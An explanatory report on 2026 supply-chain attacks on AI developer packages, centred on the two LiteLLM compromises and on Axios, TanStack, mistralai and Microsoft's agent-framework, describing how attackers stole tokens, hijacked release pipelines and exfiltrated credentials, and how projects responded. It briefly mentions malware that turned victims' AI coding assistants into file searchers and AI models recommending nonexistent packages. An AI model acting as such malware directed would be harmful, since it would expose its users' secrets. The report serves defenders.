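# Malicious package releases in AI developer tools, and the theft of API keys and model weights

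## What is a malicious package release, and why are AI tools a target?

A malicious package release is a version of genuine software that an attacker has altered and published under the project's own name. People who install or update the software in the ordinary way also get the attacker's code. In 2026 attackers repeatedly did this to packages that developers use to build AI applications, including twice to LiteLLM, a library that passes requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that sell access to AI models. The attackers mostly wanted passwords, API keys and access tokens, the credentials that let a person or program into a system.

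### Packages, registries and releases

Nearly all programmers install packages, units of reusable code that other people wrote, for tasks such as fetching web pages or talking to an AI model. Python programmers get most of their packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), and JavaScript programmers get theirs from npm. Both are registries, public services that distribute packages. Each project has its own name on the registry and publishes a series of releases. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* defines a release as "a snapshot of a Project at a particular point in time". A version number such as 1.82.6 identifies each release.

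Maintainers look after a project and are authorized to publish releases under its name. Many publish through a build pipeline (also called CI/CD), a set of automated jobs that test the code, build the files and upload them. The pipeline needs proof of identity that the registry accepts. Anyone who steals a stored publishing credential or gets control of the pipeline can publish in the maintainers' place.

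Registries don't vet what people upload. Users create 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), which followed the first LiteLLM attack. PyPI's package pages, such as *openhands-ai 1.11.0*, carry a notice describing the site as "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them". Outside researchers scan PyPI and report malware, and staff remove it, but only after the release is public.

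### What happens during an install

Installing a Python package often runs code as well as copying files. According to *Secure installs*, a documentation page for Python's standard installer, pip, installation by default "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". If a package arrives as source code, pip builds it on the user's machine by running the package's own build instructions. Ready-built packages skip that step, but their code runs as soon as a program loads it. They can also include a small startup file that Python executes every time it starts, even if no one uses the package. One of the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 had such a file, so installing it was enough for the malicious code to run, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*.

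npm used to run packages' install scripts automatically too. Since version 12, which came out in July 2026, it runs a dependency's scripts only if the user has allowed them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). This removes one opportunity for an attacker. The package's ordinary code still runs once a program loads it.

In all these cases the code runs with the permissions of the user who started it. If a developer's account can read the keys used to log into company servers, so can every package the developer installs. By default, pip and npm have no permission step like the one on phones, where the owner must approve an app before it can read the contacts.

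The developer also doesn't choose most of these packages. For example, DSPy is a framework for building AI applications and agents (programs in which a model decides on actions and carries them out in a loop). A developer installs it with one command, `pip install dspy`. If pip fetches release 3.2.1, from May 2026, it then reads a list of eighteen other packages that DSPy needs (Khattab, 2026, *dspy 3.2.1*). One is LiteLLM, version 1.64.0 or later. If LiteLLM isn't already installed, pip downloads the newest release that meets this condition and all the others, then repeats the process for the packages on LiteLLM's own list until every required package is installed.

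*DSPy with litellm replaced by litelm and numpy made optional*, which describes a slimmed-down fork called dspy-lite, reports that installing a slightly earlier DSPy release brings in 72 packages. The fork's developers have a reason to make the original look bulky, but anyone can check the count by running the install. The user asked for one package, and the rest are transitive dependencies, which are installed because another package needs them. DSPy has more of these than is typical. Arafat (2025), cited in *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), found across ten package ecosystems that one declared dependency typically brings in 8 to 10 more.

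DSPy sets a minimum version of LiteLLM but no maximum, so it accepted LiteLLM 1.107.0, the malicious release that stayed on PyPI for about two hours on 21 October 2026. Such requirements are common. *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis of the March attack by the AI company FutureSearch, found that 2,337 packages on PyPI named LiteLLM as a dependency and that 2,054 of them (88%) would have accepted the malicious versions. The count leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM only through another package. Some frameworks have since reduced their reliance on LiteLLM. DSPy did so in its 3.3.0 beta, which also dropped several dependencies, and the agent framework CrewAI now offers LiteLLM as an optional extra.

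### Lookalikes and altered releases

According to PyPI, most malware on the index comes in new packages. Attackers often give these packages names one typo away from a popular package's name, so that people install them by mistake. AI coding models also sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register the invented names. A careful person can catch most of these packages by checking the spelling, the age of the project, the number of downloads and the names of the maintainers.

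One early AI case fits neither description neatly. In December 2022 the developers of PyTorch, a widely used library for training AI models, learned that an outsider had uploaded a package to PyPI called torchtriton, the same name as a package they distributed from their own index. Because pip gave priority to the PyPI copy, people who installed PyTorch's nightly test builds on Linux between 25 and 30 December received a program that, once loaded, sent out login keys and other files. The uploader claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data, according to the cloud security company Wiz (2022).

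A malicious release of a genuine package passes all the checks above because everything the user can look at, including the package's name and the project's history, is real. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) stresses that the malicious releases of LiteLLM in March, and of the telephony package telnyx three days later, were compromises of the real projects.

Reading the source code would not have helped in March, because the attacker uploaded the altered files straight to PyPI and the public code on GitHub, where LiteLLM's developers keep it, stayed clean. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post from Mozilla.ai, emphasizes this gap between the source and the package. The post promotes Mozilla.ai's competing library, but LiteLLM's maintainers also reported in their *Security Update* (2026) that the GitHub code was untouched. In October, LiteLLM's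 own release pipeline published the malware, as Wang (2026) acknowledged in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, so even a user who insisted on the official channel would have got it.

Updating promptly can expose users to a malicious release. Security teams recommend it because updates fix known vulnerabilities, and AI packages update often. LiteLLM, for example, went from version 1.82 in March 2026 to 1.107 in October. When a project releases new versions this often, another one is unlikely to look suspicious.

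### The layers of the AI tooling stack

*Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) maps 13,486 packages connected with language models on PyPI and npm, with 28,704 dependency links between them. Sorting such packages into five layers is enough to examine what a thief could reach.

The bottom layer consists of provider client libraries, such as OpenAI's `openai` package, each of which sends requests to one company's models. These libraries need a provider key, the API key that the company issues and bills to. Developers commonly keep it in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a running program. CrewAI's documentation lists `OPENAI_API_KEY` and `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` among the usual ones. Any code in the same program can read those variables. In May 2026, attackers also compromised this layer through version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the client library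 of the French AI company Mistral, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the incident.

Routing libraries sit above the client libraries and let a program switch between providers. LiteLLM advertises one interface to more than 100 models. A program that uses several providers through it needs a key for each. A company can also run LiteLLM as a gateway, a server that holds provider keys for many applications.

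Agent frameworks supply the loop in which a model plans, acts and checks the result. LangChain offers ready-made agents that connect to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and those agents run on another package, LangGraph. An agent that answers email or edits a database needs credentials for the mailbox or the database, so agent frameworks often have access to a company's own systems as well as to its model providers.

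Tool servers let an AI agent do things such as search files or query a service. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, and many run on the developer's own laptop, under the developer's own account. That puts server login keys, code-repository passwords and cloud settings within reach. In FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, an engineer whose laptop froze in March 2026 describes one such case. The code editor Cursor had automatically started a local tool server. Without the engineer typing an install command, the launcher fetched the packages the server needed, including the newest LiteLLM, a malicious release only minutes old.

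Training libraries such as PyTorch run on machines that have expensive chips and often credentials for the storage that holds training data and saved models. A package on these machines, or on the servers that run finished models, may have direct access to model weights, the numbers learned in training that allow anyone who has them to run the model.

These layers describe what is usually nearby, but the operating system does not enforce boundaries between them. DSPy's eighteen dependencies include tqdm, which displays progress bars. In an ordinary install, tqdm runs with the same permissions as LiteLLM and could read the same provider keys, so a mundane package in the dependency tree can be as useful to an attacker as a famous one.

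Whether attackers chose AI tools for being AI tools is less clear. Kiran Raj of the security company Endor Labs, quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, described a deliberate pattern in which TeamPCP, the group behind the March attacks, went after two security scanners and then LiteLLM, all of which run where many credentials are stored. But the same campaign also spread through dozens of npm packages that had nothing to do with AI. Datadog's researchers describe an operator who moved from project to project, using the credentials from one break-in for the next, and PyPI's staff trace the LiteLLM release to a publishing token exposed through Trivy, one of the scanners. The attackers may therefore have reached LiteLLM because they had obtained a token for it. That token was worth using because LiteLLM gave access to other credentials, some of which will have been publishing tokens for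 yet more packages.

### What a thief gets from a key, a cloud role or a set of weights

A cloud role is a named set of permissions in a company's account with Amazon, Google, Microsoft or a similar provider. A program that takes on the role receives temporary credentials for it. Stealing these credentials is different from stealing a provider key, and both are very different from stealing model weights.

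| | What the thief can do | Size | Can the victim revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider key | Run the provider's models at the victim's expense | Usually under 200 characters | Yes, within minutes of noticing |
| Cloud role | Anything the role allows: read storage, start machines, fetch other secrets | Up to a few thousand characters | Yes, and its temporary credentials expire, but data already copied is gone |
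| Model weights | Run, study and modify the model for as long as they like | Gigabytes to terabytes | No |

A stolen cloud credential can give an attacker access to AI models, as a provider key does, as well as to other cloud services. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that after the October attack on LiteLLM, someone was testing stolen Amazon logins within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models they could reach. Datadog Security Labs also told victims to check which central stores of secrets an affected program could query. One cloud login may give access to a store holding far more keys than the infected machine did.

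API keys are easier to steal unnoticed than model weights because they are much smaller. The program in the PyTorch nightly case uploaded only files smaller than 99,999 bytes, a limit hundreds of times the size of any API key. A thief can send a key out in a single small request. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, or about 1.4 million times the limit. Sending that over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take nearly twenty minutes of uninterrupted traffic, which a company might notice.

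Revoking a leaked key can prevent its misuse, but someone has to do it. In May 2026, LiteLLM's staff accidentally published the master key, or administrator credential, of an internal tool. They removed the file but didn't cancel the key, and in October an attacker used it to begin the second attack. Cancelling the key before then would have stopped the attacker from using it. Stolen weights can't be cancelled, because the thief's copy works without the owner's servers.

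## How was LiteLLM made to publish malware twice in 2026?

In March 2026 an attacker stole LiteLLM's PyPI publishing token and used it to upload two altered versions of the library. In October an attacker gained control of LiteLLM's GitHub organization, the shared account that holds the project's code and release jobs, and LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published the malware. BerriAI, the company that maintains LiteLLM, had rebuilt the pipeline between the two attacks. The new pipeline closed the route used in March but gave little protection against someone who could change the pipeline itself.

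### The break-in at Trivy

The March attack began in another project, Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Development teams often run it automatically in their build pipelines. Its maintainer, Aqua Security, was breached in February 2026, then disclosed the breach and rotated credentials on 1 March, according to the security company Trend Micro. SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, traces the later attacks to one credential that Aqua rotated but did not fully revoke, so an attacker could still use the old version.

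Boost Security reports that on 19 March the attackers used the access they had kept to take over aqua-bot, an account for automated jobs, and publish a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. They also altered 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, a ready-made step for running Trivy in GitHub pipelines. A tag is a label for one state of a project's code, and whoever controls the project can move it. Pipelines that used one of the altered tags therefore fetched the attackers' code, even though nobody had changed the pipelines themselves.

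According to the security company Forcepoint, as reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), the attackers posed as real maintainers to submit code changes, then triggered Trivy's automated release pipeline. The pipeline sent the malicious program to GitHub and to two container registries, which distribute software packaged with everything it needs to run.

On 23 March the attackers used the same servers against KICS, Checkmarx's scanner for security mistakes in configuration files. They registered a web address imitating Checkmarx's name for the attack, as described in Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. LiteLLM later told its users to search their network logs for traffic to that address.

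### How the publishing token left LiteLLM's pipeline

LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. According to Snyk, the pipeline installed Trivy through apt, a standard Linux installer, without specifying a version. Trivy then sent LiteLLM's PyPI token to the attackers, in a run that Snyk dates to 24 March.

Krrish Dholakia and Ishaan Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, gave three causes in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), after a public meeting with users. The whole pipeline ran on CircleCI, a commercial service for build jobs, and all its steps shared one environment. That environment held the credentials for publishing to PyPI and the container registries as static secrets, which keep working until someone cancels them. The pipeline also did not pin Trivy.

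Fixing any one of these would have blocked the theft or made it much less useful. If the pipeline had pinned Trivy to an earlier version, the malicious one would not have run. If Trivy had run in an isolated job, the malicious version would have found no publishing credentials, which a scanner that only reads code and reports problems doesn't need. If the pipeline had used short-lived tokens, the thief would have had to use a stolen token before it expired.

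Outside accounts differ from the maintainers' on some details. Snyk says the theft happened on GitHub's build service, while Dholakia and Jaff name CircleCI. The maintainers are the better authority on which service they used, and Boost Security also links the theft to CircleCI. Forcepoint found that the malware read the token from the build machine's memory, whereas LiteLLM's executives say it read environment variables. This difference hardly affects the lesson, because code running in a shared job can often read both.

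### The two releases of 24 March

The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52, according to the security company Integrity360. They bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline, and neither version had a matching tag or release on GitHub, as asadani (2026) pointed out in *The LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, a postmortem on a personal website. Someone comparing the two sites could have noticed the mismatch, but pip doesn't compare them when it installs a package.

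In version 1.82.7, the attackers hid their code in the main file of LiteLLM's gateway, so it ran only when a program loaded that file. Thirteen minutes later, they released version 1.82.8, which kept this code and added a file that Python runs every time it starts.

The change probably shortened the attack, because the startup file accidentally caused a fork bomb, in which a program keeps launching copies of itself until the machine runs out of resources. The fork bomb froze the FutureSearch engineer's laptop, and researchers at the company had identified the malware by 11:48, Integrity360 reports. The public advisory, which Openwall (2026) reproduced on its security mailing-list site, credits Callum McMahon of FutureSearch with the report.

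The attackers then tried to disrupt the response. According to Integrity360, at 12:44 they used automated accounts to flood the GitHub discussion where users were reporting the malware. They also used compromised maintainer accounts to deface repositories and close the report as "not planned". Their access went beyond a PyPI token, since Boost Security found that they controlled Dholakia's GitHub account and exposed 70 private repositories.

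This helps explain an early uncertainty in LiteLLM's statements. Its first security notice suggested that someone may have compromised a maintainer's PyPI account, and asadani gave the same explanation. Dholakia and Jaff later described the theft of a stored publishing credential from the pipeline, which matches the PyPI staff's finding that the token leaked through Trivy. A publishing token acts on behalf of the account that created it, so a release made with a stolen token can look as if it came from a hijacked account.

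### Were the March releases available for 40 minutes or five hours?

LiteLLM's notice says the malicious versions were live from 10:39 UTC for about 40 minutes, until PyPI quarantined them, which stops ordinary users from installing a project while PyPI's staff investigate. It also asks anyone who installed LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 to check for infection. The period runs to 16:00 because, according to Dholakia and Jaff, the company had worked with PyPI to delete the files by then. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* also measures the window up to the deletion and puts it at about five and a half hours.

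The 40 minutes is an estimate of how long a normal install could fetch the malware, while the five hours runs until the files were gone. The longer period makes sense as a cautious range for people checking their systems, since a company's internal copy of PyPI might keep serving a file that PyPI itself has blocked.

The shorter figure, 40 minutes, still looks doubtful. It would mean the releases were available only until 11:19, but Integrity360 puts FutureSearch's discovery at 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload at 10:39. If PyPI acted on FutureSearch's report, the releases were available for more than an hour. But 11:48 may be when the researchers completed or published their analysis, and they or someone else may have alerted PyPI earlier.

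LiteLLM's notice included scripts, written by outside contributors, that search a company's build records for the two versions. By default they cover the period from 08:00 to 12:44, so a company that accepts LiteLLM's own cautious range would have to extend the search by more than three hours.

The malicious releases did not affect customers of LiteLLM's hosted service, people who installed the code from GitHub, or people running the official gateway image from LiteLLM's container registry. That image has fixed dependency versions, so building it did not fetch the newest LiteLLM from PyPI.

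### What LiteLLM changed after March

LiteLLM stopped publishing while it investigated with help from Google's incident-response company Mandiant and a security firm called Veria Labs. Staff compared the published versions from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with their source code on GitHub and found no sign of tampering. On 30 March, six days after the attack, they published version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline called CI/CD v2.

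The new pipeline changed how jobs, credentials and releases worked:

- LiteLLM planned to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments. A compromised scanner would then have no access to publishing credentials.
- It adopted trusted publishing for PyPI, according to the security company Penligent. PyPI would issue a short-lived token to LiteLLM's named release workflow, so the company no longer had to store a permanent one.
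- It began signing its container images with a tool called Cosign, so that users could check that an image came from LiteLLM.
- It made version tags on Docker Hub, a large container registry, impossible to redirect once published.

Dholakia and Jaff report that LiteLLM also rotated its PyPI, GitHub and Docker credentials, pinned the GitHub components in its pipeline and deleted about 6,000 open branches. A branch is a parallel copy of a project's code, and an attacker can sometimes use one to run jobs that have access to secrets. The company planned to wait before adopting new versions of its dependencies. LiteLLM said the new pipeline was meant to limit what each package could access, keep fewer sensitive values in the environment, avoid compromised packages and prevent tampering with releases.

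By October the company also required an authorized engineer to start each release and a special account to approve it. That account worked only from one physical device in LiteLLM's office, so stolen passwords or tokens would not normally have been enough to complete a release.

These measures addressed the weaknesses used in the March attack. If an attacker had compromised Trivy again, the isolated scan would have had no PyPI token to leak, and PyPI would have had no permanent token to accept. But trusted publishing also made GitHub more important, because PyPI now trusted LiteLLM's release workflow and, indirectly, anyone who could rewrite it.

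### From an unrevoked key to the owner's account

The October attack started with a mistake in May, outside the release pipeline, according to the company's final account by Wang and LiteLLM's director of security, Oliver Jensen.

The master key that staff accidentally published on 27 May was in a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. It gave access to LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system the company used to run coding agents. Staff quickly overwrote the commit, which removed the file from the public history but did not affect any copies other people had already made. They also listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked this one.

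The agents on the platform wrote code and submitted it to GitHub as pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people can review. To let them do this, LiteLLM had given the platform a token from GitHub's command-line program. The token belonged to the owner of the GitHub organization and carried the owner's full powers. LiteLLM could have created a separate account for the agents, with permission only to propose changes to certain repositories.

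On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and extract this token. GitHub normally requires users to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, such as changing an organization's security settings. According to Wang, tokens from the command-line program are exempt from that step because the user already passed two-factor authentication when creating them. From this point the attacker could do almost anything on GitHub that the owner could.

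The attacker then added changes to branches of internal repositories so that automated jobs would run and reveal the secrets available to those jobs. This exposed similar tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights. LiteLLM had deleted old branches in the spring, but the attacker could still do this, since an organization owner can create new ones. The attacker also got into several other internal systems and, Wang writes, looked there mainly for keys to AI model providers.

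On 13 October someone registered litellm.dev, a lookalike of the company's real address, litellm.ai. The malware later sent stolen data there, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language summary of the incident on the PyTorch Korea forum. The attacker therefore seems to have been planning a malicious release within three days of getting the owner's token, and waited another eight days before publishing it.

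### How the official pipeline published version 1.107.0

LiteLLM kept the code that ran its releases in a separate repository with strict rules about who could approve changes. The attacker first proposed an edit that would make the pipeline take the package's source from a repository they controlled, but they could not get the required approvals. They then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and pushed the change directly.

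The restrictions worked against the two engineers' accounts but failed against the owner's account because it had permission to remove them.

LiteLLM had temporarily suspended the rule that required the device in its office, so that week any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. The attacker had tokens for two engineers, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

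Wang attributes the relaxed rule to a push for more frequent releases and backports, which are fixes applied to older versions that customers still use. At the time, the company was also releasing a fix for a critical flaw in the paid version of its gateway that let an outsider without a login gain administrator rights. It completed the fix on 6 October and gave it privately to paying customers before telling the public, as LiteLLM (2026) described in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*. Staff therefore had to build, test and publish every release twice, and for three weeks the release engineers spent most of their time on backports. LiteLLM doesn't say that the private fix caused the change in the approval rule, but the fix added to the release and backport work to which Wang attributes the change.

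Wang argues that even if the rule had stayed strict, the attacker could have relaxed or removed it with the owner's token. That is plausible, since they had just done the same to the repository's other restrictions. According to Wang, the attacker used two engineers' tokens because this left fewer suspicious entries in the audit logs. If so, the strict rule would at least have forced the attacker to take another conspicuous step. It's less clear that anyone would have reacted in time, since disabling the repository's restrictions was already conspicuous and LiteLLM learned of the attack only after the malware was public.

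The pipeline published 1.107.0 to PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, and to two container registries a few minutes later. The company became aware of the release shortly before 13:00. It was early morning in California, and Wang writes that removing the container images took longer because colleagues had to wake the people with access. Park gives the times for each registry:

| Registry | Malicious files available on 21 October (UTC) | Duration |
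|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:40 to 13:23 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| GitHub's container registry | 11:47 to 13:51 | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| Docker Hub | 11:47 to 14:20 | 2 hours 33 minutes |

These times are more precise than the March ones and less disputed. Martin reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Park notes that this count includes automated copying and so overstates the number of infected machines.

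Users of the official gateway image, who had been safe in March, were exposed this time. The attacker's pipeline run replaced the images behind general-purpose tags such as `latest` and `main-stable`, which many users rely on to get the newest version. LiteLLM's rule against redirecting published version tags did not prevent this, because tags such as `latest` have to move with each release and the version number 1.107.0 had never been used. Paying customers who got their software from the temporary private registry avoided the malware, although the company had set up the registry for a different reason.

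Inspecting the official 1.107.0 source on GitHub would not have revealed the malware either. Park reports that this source was clean, because the pipeline had built the release from the attacker's repository. The container images also carried LiteLLM's genuine signature, since its own pipeline had signed them.

### What LiteLLM got wrong on the day

LiteLLM posted updates during the investigation, and some turned out to be wrong. At 20:30 UTC on 21 October, it said it believed it had identified the attack chain. According to Park's summary of that account, the attacker had found a developer's GitHub token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM installation that was open to the internet. The company had not yet established how the attacker first got in.

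Two days later Wang and Jensen gave the account above. The attacker had used the master key leaked in May to get into the agent platform, and took the token from there. The token belonged to the owner of the GitHub organization, so the attacker could override restrictions that would have stopped an ordinary developer. LiteLLM left its first post online as a record, added a notice that some of its assumptions were inaccurate or incomplete, and directed readers to the later post.

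The first post's claim that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls", which Martin's news report repeated, also deserves more scepticism than it has received. Judging by the final account, the controls were not very independent. The master key led to the owner's token, which led to the engineers' tokens and allowed the attacker to remove the repository's restrictions. The most independent control was the approval device in the office, and LiteLLM had suspended its use.

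### Changes since October

LiteLLM began by assuming that the attacker had copied all of the company's credentials. It locked its public registries and removed every account from its GitHub organization except one that it was confident the attacker hadn't reached. It then began revoking every token for every internal system and outside service, including those with no sign of misuse. This response was much broader than the one in May, when staff had a specific list of exposed keys and missed one.

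The company also replaced its release-signing key on 23 October and announced a move to keyless signing on 15 November. With keyless signing, the release workflow proves its identity each time and receives a temporary certificate, so LiteLLM no longer has to keep a long-lived secret key. LiteLLM's notes for a 4 December release, collected in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), include instructions to check that the signature came from the release workflow in LiteLLM's own repository.

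With keyless signing, LiteLLM no longer has a signing key for an attacker to steal. But it would probably not have prevented the October release, because the attacker altered the official release process, and a signature from that process would still have been valid. To stop an attack like that, a company has to limit what any one account, including the owner's, can do to the release process. *What we are changing after October 21*, another LiteLLM post, discusses the hardening done after March, why it failed in October, and the company's further commitments.

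LiteLLM has also made the private registry permanent. Staff argue that attackers can now use AI models to compare a new release with the previous one and work out which flaw it fixes. Giving customers the most severe fixes first lets them update before that happens. In the October trial, LiteLLM struggled to reach every affected customer and confirm that each had updated, so it kept the fix private for a week longer than intended. Users of the free version also have to wait for fixes that others already have, although the flaw in the trial affected only paying customers. LiteLLM says it is considering how to support free users through the registry.

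Separately, the security company Trail of Bits reviewed LiteLLM's code for flaws as part of a program it runs with OpenAI. LiteLLM planned to release the resulting fixes over three to four weeks. Flaws in the code played no part in either malicious release.

### Who carried out the attacks?

Security companies attribute the March campaign to TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780, according to SOCRadar. The strongest public evidence is Snyk's finding that the malicious Trivy release carried the same credential-stealing code, and sent data to the same servers, as the group's later operations. Boost Security also describes a pattern in which the group quietly steals credentials, uses them to publish malicious software and then taunts its victims in public. The vandalism of LiteLLM's repositories fits that pattern. Trend Micro also links the campaign to TeamPCP, but discusses difficulties with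 attribution and gaps in public knowledge of the group.

Two alleged members of TeamPCP face charges in Australia. The charges alone would not establish who was responsible for each break-in in a campaign that covered several registries and many projects.

The October attacker was still unidentified five days after the release, according to Martin's report. Similarities with March include a lookalike web address and malware that runs whenever Python starts, but security companies had published detailed descriptions of both by October, so anyone could have copied them. In March the group drew attention to itself during the response, whereas the October attacker tried to avoid attracting notice in the audit logs, if Wang is right about the use of two engineers' tokens. This is weak evidence of a different group, since the same people could have become more careful in seven months.

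## Which other AI packages were compromised, and how?

In the two attacks on LiteLLM, the attackers published with a stolen token in March and through a release pipeline they controlled in October. Attackers used both methods against many other projects in 2026. Some also released worms, programs that spread by themselves. These worms search an infected machine for publishing credentials, then use them to publish altered versions of every package the credentials cover.

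Several of the affected packages are built for AI work, including Mistral's client library, Microsoft's Agent Framework, and Guardrails AI, which checks the inputs and outputs of language models. Axios and keyv are general-purpose JavaScript packages, which AI developers may install as transitive dependencies.

| Package | Date in 2026 | How the attacker could publish | What set off the malicious code |
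|---|---|---|---|
| Axios (npm) | 31 March | Took over the lead maintainer's computer and npm account | Installing it |
| TanStack (npm) | 11 May | Ran code inside the project's release job | Installing it |
| mistralai (PyPI) | 12 May | Infected a developer's device | Loading it on Linux |
| keyv (npm) | 4 August | Took over the maintainer's GitHub account | Installing it |
| agent-framework (PyPI) | 17 November | Unknown, probably a direct upload | Starting Python |

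### Earlier attacks

Attackers used all of these methods before 2026. In December 2024 an attacker used a pull request to make the pipeline of Ultralytics, a Python library for recognizing objects in images, publish releases containing a cryptocurrency miner. Days later the attacker published more malicious releases with an old PyPI token, which Ultralytics had left active after moving to trusted publishing. In August 2025 attackers exploited a flaw in the automated jobs of Nx, a JavaScript build tool, to steal its npm token. Their malware tried to make AI coding assistants on victims' machines search for valuable files. The first Shai-Hulud worm appeared in September 2025. *Mini Shai-Hulud*, by the security company Tenable, describes it as the first self-replicating malware observed on npm. A second version followed in November, with better credential theft and code for wiping files.

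### Axios and other hijacked accounts

The two main version lines of Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, typically get over 100 million and 83 million downloads a week, according to *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026). On 31 March 2026, a week after the first LiteLLM attack, an attacker published a malicious release in each line.

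The attacker had spent about two weeks deceiving the lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, whose account appears in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026). Posing as the founder of a real company, the attacker invited Saayman to a Slack workspace with the company's branding and what seem to have been fake employee profiles, then arranged a video meeting with several apparent participants. During the meeting, Saayman got a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which gave the attacker remote control of the computer and access to the npm account.

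The attacker published the first malicious Axios release at 00:21 UTC and the second at around 01:00. Both added a dependency that the attacker had put on npm the day before. Installing either release also installed this dependency, whose install script set up a backdoor on Windows, macOS or Linux. Users began reporting the problem at about 01:00, but the attacker used Saayman's account to delete their reports from GitHub. Another Axios contributor told the community about the deletions and contacted npm, which removed the releases at 03:15.

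Google and Microsoft both attribute the Axios attack to North Korea. Larsen and colleagues at Google name UNC1069, a financially motivated group active since at least 2018. They found that the backdoor was an updated version of one the group had used before. Both versions contacted their servers in the same way, with the same uncommon identifying text, and saved files in the same places. Google also traced a server in the attack to a VPN connection the group had used earlier. Microsoft (2026) names Sapphire Sleet, its term for a North Korean state actor. Google treats TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM, as a separate actor, so the Axios attack does not appear to belong to the same campaign.

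Account takeovers continued in June. Vivian Voss describes two on a personal blog: one at Mastra, a JavaScript framework for building AI agents, and another that led to 32 malicious packages under a Red Hat name on npm. Voss points out that many security scanners look for entries in CVE, the standard public list of software flaws. An account takeover is not a software flaw, so it gets no CVE entry, and those scanners had nothing to match during the 88 minutes of the Mastra attack. A scanner using a different, open list of security advisories flags the malicious dependency.

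### The agent-framework releases

On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious releases of `agent-framework`, Microsoft's Python package for building AI agents. *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a timeline that draws on the security company StepSecurity. Version 1.26.1 went up at 20:35 UTC. PyPI quarantined it at 21:06, which stopped people from downloading that release but did not stop the attacker from publishing another. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded version 1.26.2, which PyPI quarantined at 21:16. The two releases were available for about 39 minutes in total.

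The evidence suggests that the attacker uploaded the malicious release directly, as with the LiteLLM releases in March. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (2026), by Benjamin Read and two colleagues at the security company Wiz, reports no matching release on GitHub and no malicious code in the project's main branch. Microsoft normally publishes the package in two file formats, along with the same version of a companion package. The attacker uploaded only one format of version 1.26.1, which still required the previous version of the companion package.

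As of 22 November, Microsoft had not explained how the attacker got permission to upload, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*. Earlier in the year, an attacker used a stolen PyPI token to compromise another Microsoft package, durabletask, but the Wiz researchers have not linked the two incidents.

Both releases added a startup file to run the malware every time Python started, as Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* also describes. The number of successful thefts was probably small. The malware sent its data to a free public service for inspecting web requests, and the Wiz researchers confirmed that the service captured at most 50 requests. The package normally gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly 160 in 39 minutes, some of them automated. A machine that started Python several times could have sent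 several requests, so there may have been far fewer than 50 victims, though each request could have contained working credentials.

### How TanStack's own pipeline published 84 malicious versions

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. One of them, `@tanstack/react-router`, gets more than 12 million downloads a week, according to the security company Socket, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two for each. This began the largest wave of Mini Shai-Hulud, the fourth generation of the worm.

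TanStack's founder, Tanner Linsley, wrote a detailed postmortem the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. The attacker gained the ability to publish through a pull request, which anyone with a GitHub account can open, without stealing an npm password or token from TanStack.

A pull request from a stranger may contain malicious code, so GitHub can make automated jobs wait for a maintainer's approval before running on it. TanStack had set up two jobs in a way that skipped this approval. One of them built the stranger's version of the software to measure how the proposed change would affect its size, and building it ran the stranger's code.

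The person who wrote the size-measuring job had recognized the danger and tried to limit the job to read-only permissions. That limit did not cover the cache, where GitHub stores files to speed up later jobs, and the release job used the same cache. The attacker's code put altered files there, and they remained after the attacker emptied and closed the pull request.

Nearly eight hours later, TanStack's maintainers accepted two unrelated changes. Each started the release job, which loaded the altered files. Because TanStack used trusted publishing, the job could get a publishing token from npm. The attacker's code took this token and uploaded the malicious versions itself. Both jobs failed their tests, so TanStack's official publishing step never ran.

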